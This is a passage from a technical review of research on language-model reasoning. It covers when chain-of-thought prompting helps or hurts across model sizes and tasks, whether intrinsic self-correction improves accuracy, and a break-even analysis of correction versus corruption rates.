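| Trained on polynomials | 29.0% | 20.8% | 23% |

Shorter chains have fewer than 1,000 characters, and the last column averages the other two, weighted by how often each model wrote chains of each length. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 16 points from relevant training and lost about 5 from irrelevant training, with most of the loss in the longer chains.

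Javanmard and colleagues ran this experiment to check a theory of when more reasoning hurts. In their mathematical model, a one-layer network receives pairs of inputs and outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and estimates the weights. It is trained to do this in one step. At test time it can repeat the step to refine its estimate, which stands in for a longer chain of thought.

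The inputs vary along several directions, and each direction represents a skill. Let $r$ be how strongly a direction features in the training data and $t$ how strongly it features in the test task. In the simplest case, where the prompts are long and the directions are the same in training and testing, the error remaining in that direction after $k$ steps is

$$e_k = \left(1 - \frac{t}{r}\right)^k e_0.$$

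If $t = r$, one step removes the error. If $t$ is 1.5 times $r$, each step overshoots but still halves the error. If $t$ is three times $r$, each step doubles it, and after five steps the error is 32 times its original size. The error grows when $t$ is more than $2r$. The network learned to make large corrections along a direction that hardly varied in training, and those corrections are too large when the direction varies a lot.

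They found the same behavior in a GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million parameters. When the test task depended on directions that were scarce in the network's training data, more steps made its estimates worse.

This gives a reason, unrelated to model size, for steps to do harm rather than merely fail to help. If it also applies to language, PaLM 8B may have lost accuracy because it had seen too few worked solutions of the right kind. But estimating weights is very different from solving word problems, and the Qwen experiment is only a loose test. Each model's own chain lengths determined which questions fell in which column, so the columns compare different questions, and harder questions tend to have longer chains. A direct test would make one model reason for different lengths of time on the same question.

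### Small models that gain a lot

Many studies have reported that language models below 10 billion parameters gain nothing from extra reasoning. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) reported the opposite for models that take images as well as text. They tested nine prompting and sampling methods on 13 instruction-tuned models and concluded that capable models with 2 to 8 billion parameters benefited most.

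These are the gains in points from chain-of-thought prompting on visual mathematics problems (WeMath), visual logic puzzles (LogicVista) and questions about everyday scenes that need little reasoning (RealWorldQA):

| Model | WeMath | LogicVista | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +20.5 | +5.4 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +13.3 | +16.7 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +16.6 | +14.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +13.4 | +22.1 | −2.6 |
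| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +7.1 | −0.9 | −4.3 |

On WeMath, the smallest model gained most. When it sampled several chains and took the most common answer, its score rose from 35.5% to 64.3%, almost matching the 66.0% that the 32-billion-parameter model scored without reasoning. But on LogicVista, the largest Qwen3 model gained most and the smallest gained least, so "smaller models benefit most" is too general. The table does rule out a threshold anywhere near 100 billion parameters.

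Comparing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen3-VL-8B is more informative because the models are nearly the same size and their baselines are within two points of each other on all three benchmarks. Yet the newer model gained 9 points more on WeMath and 15 more on LogicVista. Neither size nor baseline accuracy would have predicted this difference. Training is the most likely cause, although the two generations may also differ in design.

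Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) found in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* that most existing methods failed to improve SmolVLM2, a model with 2.2 billion parameters. Taking a majority vote over eight sampled answers lowered its average over nine benchmarks from 43.8 to 36.4. Nearly all of that drop comes from one multiple-choice test, where the score fell from 68.5% to 3.1%. That is far below what guessing would score, so it looks like another failure to read the model's answers.

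The sampled answers also averaged fewer than ten tokens, so the vote was among answers with hardly any reasoning. Sammani and colleagues observed that SmolVLM2 often answers directly even when asked to think first. If so, its threshold is about instruction following, since a model can't gain from reasoning steps it doesn't write.

A small model also needs enough tokens to finish its chain of thought. *Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3.5-4B on multilingual exam questions with images. Raising the limit on each chain from about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens recovered 3.7 points, while doubling the number of chains from 8 to 16 added 0.15. The choice of model made the largest difference, at 11.4 points.

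### Tasks that depend on close reading

RealWorldQA mostly tests perception, and reasoning in steps lowered four of the five scores in the table. InternVL-3.5-4B, from another model family, fell from 66.0% to 51.6%, while the 38-billion-parameter version lost less than two points. Sammani and colleagues found that the models attend to the image mainly at the start of a chain and then rely more and more on the text they have already written, and they traced the problem to this. Deleting the image from the model's memory after about 200 tokens hardly affected accuracy. An early misreading is therefore unlikely to be corrected, and later text builds on it. Cutting off Qwen3-VL-4B's chains at 300 tokens lowered its WeMath score by 11.3 points but raised its RealWorldQA score by 0.8.

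Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with text in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, which tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on patient records and consultations, such as extracting information or classifying a disease. Asking for steps lowered the average score of 82 models, and none of the other 13 gained more than 2.2 points. Even GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and weaker models lost more. Chance errors in the baseline scores would instead make weaker models appear to lose less.

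The losses grew with the length of the chain and were smaller when the chain kept to the medical concepts in the record. Unreadable answers may again explain some of the weaker models' extra loss. Wu, Xie and colleagues limited their analysis of medical concepts to models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time, so some models presumably fell short of that. Still, the strong models' losses suggest that on some tasks the prompt isn't worthwhile, however capable the model is.

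### When training absorbs the technique

A chain-of-thought prompt adds little for models that already reason by default. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report. They asked each of the 198 PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per prompt.

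| Model | Built-in reasoning | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | No | +13.5 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | No | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | Yes | −3.3 |

Three points is about six questions. The prompt made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer, and it made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini Flash 2.5 got right all 25 times fell by 13.1 points. For Gemini Pro 1.5, which has no built-in reasoning, that share fell by 17.2 points even though its average didn't fall.

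A reasoning model told to answer directly gives a shorter visible reply, but it still works through the problem first, as it was trained to do. Its baseline therefore already includes reasoning, and the direct and chain-of-thought prompts measure nearly the same thing.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* shows the transition in three models of nearly equal size. Mathstral's developers trained it specifically for multi-step mathematics, and Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning results. Llama-3.1 had no such specialization. Their GSM8K scores were:

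| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Best with benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

The phrase added 14 points for Llama and about 2 each for Mathstral and Qwen. Mathstral and Qwen had higher baselines, which left less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the difference, because the phrase removed 43% of Llama's errors, compared with 14% of Mathstral's and 20% of Qwen's.

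One problem in the paper is to find how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after someone spills a liter. Given only the problem, Mathstral worked through it and correctly answered 15 liters. Llama first answered 16 liters, reached 15 in its working, and then reasoned its way back to 16. Prompting a model to write its steps before its answer helps with this fault.

Worked examples from the benchmark raised Llama's score by 13 points and lowered Mathstral's by almost 10. When the examples were Mathstral's own solutions, it scored up to 83.6%, about the same as with no examples, so the drop came from imitating an unfamiliar style.

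Plain prompts can still help a strong recent model a lot if the baseline answers omit reasoning. Sammani and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for answers in a fixed format, with and without a request for reasoning steps. On visual mathematics questions, the request raised its score from 52.2% to 82.4%.

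## Models correcting their own answers without outside feedback

Intrinsic self-correction asks a model to review its own answer and try again without outside feedback. In 2023 experiments, this lowered the scores of GPT-4 as well as those of weaker models, so at that point it wasn't a technique that helped only capable models. Later experiments found gains on some tasks, most clearly where an answer is easy to check.

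### Answer, review, answer again

The usual procedure calls the model $M$ three times. With a question $x$ and fixed instructions $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the calls are

$$y_0 = M(x, p_1), \quad c = M(x, p_1, y_0, p_2), \quad y_1 = M(x, p_1, y_0, p_2, c, p_3).$$

The first call to the model produces an answer $y_0$, the second a review $c$, and the third a new answer $y_1$. Another round repeats the last two calls, so two rounds take five calls in total. The correction is intrinsic if the model's only input is the question, the instructions and its own earlier output, and the instructions are the same whether $y_0$ is right or wrong. A test result or a hint that the answer is wrong counts as external feedback.

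*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. In one, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 answered $18 because it removed a quarter of the guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, counting the absences twice. When given the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," it found the mistake and corrected its answer to $24.

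In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. After the same instruction, it reported a mistake here too and replaced the right answer with a wrong one.

### Why the first answer wasn't already right

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer without outside feedback didn't give the correct one at first. They suggest that a good first prompt already gets the best answer the model can give. Asking the model to review its answer adds text that doesn't help with the question and may push the model toward a different answer.

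One reason a second attempt could still be better is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding such an assignment can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list.

Reviewing an answer also gives the model room for more reasoning. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, compare self-correction to chain-of-thought prompting for this reason. They tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When the first prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the model scored 75.35%, and having it review its answer, with reasoning before the verdict, raised this to 75.92%. But asking for reasoning in the first prompt also gave 75.92%, so if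 extra reasoning is the only benefit of self-correction, a single call can provide it.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they have learned enough to give the right one, so a second attempt might succeed. However, the model can make the same kind of mistake when it retries questions it first got right, so retrying helps only if the model can identify which answers to keep.

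Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that a model can't become less uncertain about the answer by rereading its own output, since the output contains no outside information. By the same argument, a chain of thought shouldn't help either, yet it often raises accuracy. A math problem already contains the information needed to solve it, but the model still has to work through the steps.

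### The 2023 experiment

Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions and all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, and the other models answered random samples of 200. The last column gives scores from runs that used oracle labels (the known correct answers) to determine when to stop revising.

| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With oracle label |
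|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not tested |
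| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Without the label, every model lost accuracy on both tests. Some losses were tiny, such as GPT-4-Turbo's on GSM8K, where it ended with three fewer correct answers than it started with. Llama-2-70B ended with 51 fewer out of 200, far too many to be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Its accuracy fell sharply on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question, and a model told to look for problems can easily find a reason to prefer one of them.

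Two earlier methods had shown large gains, RCI on these two tests and Reflexion on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Huang and colleagues traced both methods' gains to their use of oracle labels, which are the known correct answers. The program checks each answer against the label and stops as soon as one is right, so revision can raise the score but cannot lower it.

When only wrong answers are revised, even random guessing can look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the questions wrong. If a program made up to two different random guesses among the other four options for each of those questions, it would find the right answer half the time. That would raise accuracy to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached by revising its own answers.

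GSM8K answers are much harder to guess, and GPT-3.5 still corrected about a third of its wrong answers on that benchmark when the correct labels were used to identify them. So it could often produce a right answer on another try, but it couldn't identify which answers were wrong without the labels.

### Equal calls and equal prompts

Self-correction also uses more calls than a single answer, and several calls can improve accuracy without any correction. Huang and colleagues tested this with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of ChatGPT read and criticize one another's answers. They compared it with self-consistency, where a program samples several independent answers and takes the most common one. The GSM8K scores were:

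| Responses per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored higher than a single answer, which got 76.7%, but no higher than a vote among the same number of responses. The second round of debate did not improve the score, but the vote improved by almost three points when it included three more responses.

The other control concerns the first prompt. Self-Refine tested a method in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its output. One task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that all the concepts had to appear, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. With GPT-3.5 and these prompts, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Huang and colleagues then added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all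 of the concepts. The first attempt now used 81.8% of them, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

These results don't establish a size threshold. GPT-4 also failed to correct its own answers, and on GSM8K it lost more points than GPT-3.5, partly because it started with more right answers. The experiment shows that 2023 models generally failed at self-correction, and that the failure was far worse in Llama-2-70B, a weaker model, and in GPT-3.5 on one of the tests.

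### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues replied that the prompts and the sampling were at fault. They asked GPT-3.5 where one can find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with this answer, it said that snakes live in other places too and switched to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

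They compared three sets of prompts on six benchmarks. One set told the model to find problems, and another asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided both "problem" and "correct". These are the overall scores:

| Model | First answer | Find problems | Correct or incorrect | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
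| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

The prompts' wording accounts for a loss of almost 12 points in Llama-3.1-8B. But removing the bias left gains of only about one point, and the method takes three calls instead of one. With the neutral prompts, GPT-3.5 got just one more question right on CommonSenseQA. Mistral-7B, the weakest model, was also the only one that the biased prompts didn't harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if there were a capability threshold.

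The case for setting the temperature to zero is weaker. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Liu and colleagues argue that randomness can flip the yes-or-no verdict in a model's review of its answer. GPT-3.5 did worse at higher temperatures, apparently because it tended to give its verdict before its reasons. GPT-4-Turbo, which gave its reasons first, was hardly affected. But Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B at zero temperature, and both still lost accuracy.

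Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on math and logic questions. With neutral prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points, the 7-billion model 4.3 and the 14-billion model 11.7. The gains rose with size, but the largest probably came from the second attempt repairing a problem with the first answers, perhaps their format. The 14-billion model began at 74.5% on GSM8K, below the 3-billion model's 85.2%, and after correction it was no better overall than the 7-billion model.

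In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) ran a broader test on 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. In one experiment, 11 models revised the same first answers to yes-or-no reading questions under five different instructions. Average accuracy fell with all five, though it fell least with the neutral instruction.

Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K was for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after revision, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. However, *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* had measured 67.3% for the same model with only the problem in the prompt. Revision still left the model 24 points below that normal first attempt, so the gain was mostly recovery from a bad setup.

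### Where a second attempt helps

*Beyond Output Critique* describes prompted self-feedback as brittle and mostly suited to large models with strong baselines. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found a less orderly picture with CorrectBench, a comparison of correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over their models, the GSM8K baseline was 86.5%, and the intrinsic methods changed it as follows:

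| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| CoVe (the model writes and answers checking questions) | +5.8 |
| Self-Refine | +5.3 |
| RCI | +0.5 |
| Reflexion without its tools | −18.8 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, for comparison | +5.5 |

On GSM8K, the best intrinsic self-correction methods did no better than chain-of-thought prompting. On the harder MATH problems, CoVe gained 4.2 points and Self-Refine gained 6.7, while chain-of-thought prompting lost 2.5.

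The most striking gain in CorrectBench is on GPQA, where Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The lower baseline suggests many first answers were incomplete or unreadable, and the gain may largely come from putting answers in a usable form. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tests.

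The form of the answer also matters. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each could revise its answers up to five times.

In the free-form version, the first one or two rounds fixed many errors. After that, accuracy leveled off or fell as the models drifted away from the question and changed right answers to wrong ones. When given answer options, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept right ones but seldom corrected wrong ones. Larger models were more accurate on the harder questions, but they didn't keep improving from round to round either.

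This stability contrasts with GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple-choice. Rahmani and colleagues only asked the models to review their previous responses and give a final answer, while the prompt in the 2023 experiment told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer. A fixed list of options seems to help models keep right answers only if the prompt doesn't push them to change those answers.

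The clearest gains come from tasks where the model can check its work. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models solve SAT problems and then revisit their answers:

| Model | First answer | Revised | Gain | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | +30.3 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | +22.2 | 57% |
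| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | +18.0 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | +14.1 | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | +3.0 | 100% |

The weakest model gained the most points because it had the most errors to fix, but the stronger models generally removed a larger share of their errors. All five models improved, so if there is a threshold on this task, it lies below Mistral Large. Revision changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the problems, compared with up to 13% on two harder benchmarks of reasoning and expert knowledge.

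Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy the answers in each part of the reasoning benchmark are to check. Self-correction helped more on the parts rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). But a model also needs some competence at the task to benefit. Mistral Large scored almost zero at the word-guessing game Wordle, and revising its guesses didn't help. The study has no control that used the same number of model calls without self-correction, so a single longer attempt might have achieved some of the same gains.

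Tao and colleagues gave people and models the same two attempts at 709 multiple-choice math questions. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 78.7%, and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five main models, rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. When asked to predict a reviewer's rating from a film review, all five models did worse on the second attempt, while people did better. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. People may have paid more attention the second time, but their improvement shows that these questions leave room for useful revision.

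### Training a model to revise

Training might produce reliable self-correction even if prompts don't. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate cases in which it had successfully corrected itself on MATH problems. The trained model's accuracy still fell from 55.4% on its first attempt to 41.2% on its second. When they added examples in which both attempts were right, the model learned to leave its answers almost unchanged.

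Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. A model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and then repeating it, so it needn't learn to correct anything. Their method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. The first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write, so the model still has mistakes to practice on. The second stage trains both attempts and adds to the reward for the second attempt a bonus of

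$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Fixing an error earns a bonus of $\alpha$, spoiling a right answer costs $\alpha$, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra. The known answers are necessary only during training, so at test time the correction is intrinsic.

Here are the results on 500 MATH problems, with correction and corruption rates calculated from the published shares:

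| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, simple prompt | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Untrained, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 7% | 8% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

With SCoRe training, self-correction went from lowering the model's accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4, which is the paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points. Of this, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers.

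SCoRe also beat majority voting when both used the same number of solutions, which debate had not done. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts added 7.4 points, while 16 first attempts and 16 corrections added 10.5. But SCoRe changes the model's weights, so it doesn't show that a prompt can bring out the same ability in a model without this training.

### Revision inside a reasoning model's chain

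Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "Wait", and then check it before they reply. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much this checking helps. They located every candidate answer in the reasoning of eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of math problems, and compared the first candidate with the final answer.

More than 90% of the passages after the first candidate answer only confirmed the previous candidate. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. These later passages took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy for all eight models by 1.4 to 3.5 points, a small gain for the tokens used. The models also revised more on easy problems than on hard ones, where revision could have helped more.

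Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, compared the first full solution in a chain with the later ones and found that the later ones did more harm than good. On AIME 2025 problems, excluding those where both were right, Qwen3-8B's later solutions replaced a right first answer with a wrong one in 15.5% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 5.4%. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 13.0% and 7.1%, so the larger model did better but still lost more right answers than it gained. Kang and colleagues' comparison is the better guide to overall accuracy, because it scores the model's final answer and includes problems the model got right throughout.

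One contrary result comes from models that reason in their internal states instead of in text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such a model settled on one option and then switched to another on 32% of questions, and its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question's wording, compared with 25% expected by chance. This looks like real error correction, although the questions on which the model switched may also have been easier.

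Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reasoning chains that contain a lot of checking. They cut chains off after one to six candidate answers and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest chains gave a final accuracy about 4 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and correcting them afterward for only 0.3.

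## When a second attempt gains more than it loses

SCoRe training improved revision mostly by making the model change fewer right answers to wrong ones. Every kind of revision can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones, and the balance depends heavily on how often the model's first answer was right.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a model's baseline accuracy is $p$. The correction rate $c$ is the share of its wrong answers that a revision makes right, and the corruption rate $g$ is the share of its right answers that the revision makes wrong. The new accuracy consists of the right answers that survive and the wrong ones that the model fixes:

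$$p' = p(1-g) + (1-p)c.$$

The gain is $(1-p)c - pg$, which is positive only if

$$c > g\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor $p/(1-p)$ is the number of right answers a model could spoil for each wrong one it could fix. It is 1 at a baseline accuracy of 50%, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A model at 95% therefore loses accuracy if it spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it fixes every error.

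Here are three invented models:

| Model | Baseline | Correction rate | Corruption rate | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 60% | 25% | 10% | 64% |
| Strong | 90% | 25% | 10% | 83.5% |
| Weak | 30% | 5% | 30% | 24.5% |

The middling and strong models have the same correction and corruption rates, but the strong model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil. Out of 100 answers, the middling model fixes 10 and spoils 6, while the strong one fixes 2.5 and spoils 9. At that correction rate, the strong model gains only if its corruption rate is below 2.8%, while the middling model gains at any rate up to almost 17%. The weak model makes many errors, but it fixes few of them and spoils nearly a third of its right answers.

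Revision can therefore fail to raise accuracy for weak and strong models alike. If better models fix more of their errors and spoil fewer right answers, revision starts to help at some level of ability. But $p/(1-p)$, the ratio of right to wrong first answers, also rises with baseline accuracy, so revision stops helping at a higher level unless the corruption rate falls fast enough to offset that rise.

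### Corruption rates in real models

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, recommends a paired audit, which scores the same tasks by the same rule before and after a revision and counts how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Most published results give only the total number of right answers before and after. In the 2023 self-correction experiment, for example, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it fixed between zero and nine and spoiled between eight and 17. The correction rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the corruption rate between 4% and 9%.

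The run with oracle labels couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one, so it must have fixed four answers to end at 195. If GPT-4 also fixed four without the labels, it changed 12 right answers to wrong ones, or about 6% of those it had right. With a baseline accuracy of 60%, the same rates of fixing and spoiling answers would have raised accuracy by 14 points.

Llama-2-70B lost accuracy in that experiment for a different reason. Its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, so it must have changed at least 29.8% of its right answers to wrong ones.

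More recent models show the same contrast. Stav and colleagues published all four counts for BBEH, a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks. These are the rates for its open-ended questions, with the highest corruption rate each model could have had without losing accuracy:

| Model | Baseline | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even corruption rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 15% | 24% | 75% | +8.6 |
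| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 34% | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 40% | +11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% | 24% | 25% | 39% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 2.2% | +1.4 |

On its second attempt, Flash Lite changed a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro would have lost accuracy if it had changed one in 40 of its right answers to wrong ones.

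In Zhang's tests, two Llama models each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers, but one gained accuracy and the other lost it. Llama-3.1-8B began with only 230 right answers on GSM8K, partly because of a poor setup. It fixed 381 answers and spoiled 44, and would have gained accuracy even if it had spoiled all 230. Llama-3.1-70B began with 2,921 right answers out of 3,270 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It fixed 122 and spoiled 159, a corruption rate of 5.4%, but it needed a rate below 4.2% to gain accuracy. Olmo-3.1-32B fixed only 20.7% of its errors on the same questions, but it spoiled just 1.4% of its right answers and gained 1.7 points.

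Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, derive the same break-even condition and report that only models with corruption rates below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy under repeated revision. Three models did: o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 lost accuracy. A prompt that put verification first cut GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. This is good evidence that corruption caused the loss, and that removing it does little more than restore baseline accuracy. The 0.5% boundary applies only to their models and tasks, since Olmo and all the weaker models on BBEH gained accuracy with higher corruption rates.

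### What happens after many rounds

If the two rates stay the same from one round to the next, the accuracy after round $t+1$ is

$$p_{t+1} = c + (1-c-g)\,p_t.$$

Accuracy stops changing once the model spoils as many answers as it fixes in each round, which happens when $(1-p)c = pg$, or at

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Each round multiplies the remaining distance from this limit by $1-c-g$, so

$$p_t = p^* + (1-c-g)^t\,(p_0 - p^*).$$

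With $c = 0.25$ and $g = 0.10$, accuracy approaches a limit of 71.4%, and each round closes 35% of the remaining gap. After five rounds, the model that began at 60% reaches 70.1%, and the one that began at 90% falls to 73.6%. The limit is the break-even baseline, so revision raises the accuracy of a model that starts below it and lowers the accuracy of one that starts above it. For the weak model in the invented example, the limit is 14.3%.

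Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this recursion and tested it. They estimated the rates from one round of revision, predicted the next rounds and compared the predictions with five real rounds. The predicted and real curves matched closely for the model-dataset combinations they ran, which were part of a grid of eight models and eight datasets. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of first answers that ranged from 0% to 100% right in steps of 20 percentage points, and accuracy converged to the same value each time.

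The prompt changes the limit that accuracy approaches over repeated rounds. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, its accuracy fell round by round toward a limit below its baseline. With oracle labels, $g$, the rate at which correct answers become wrong, is zero, so the limit is 100%, however low the correction rate. Yang and colleagues therefore expect more from external feedback than from further rounds of intrinsic self-correction.

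The prediction depends on the rates staying constant. In these experiments the model saw only its latest answer, and Llama3-8B's rates barely changed over the rounds. But if a model fixes its easy errors first, the correction rate should fall because the remaining errors are harder.

### Are a strong model's errors harder to fix?

The argument for a lower threshold assumed that better models fix a larger share of their errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found the opposite and called it the accuracy-correction paradox. Li chose 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and had three models revise only the answers they got wrong:

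| Model | Baseline | Fixed in one attempt | 95% interval | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 6–35% | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 22–37% | 90 of 148 (61%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 20–34% | 114 of 168 (68%) |

The difference in single attempts is weak evidence, because the intervals overlap and three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5. The three-round results are stronger evidence. If each round corrected remaining errors at the same rate as the single attempt, GPT-3.5 would fix 61% of its errors within three rounds, Claude 64% and DeepSeek 42%. GPT-3.5 and Claude came close to those figures, but DeepSeek fixed only 20%, which suggests that further attempts could correct almost none of the errors left after its first.

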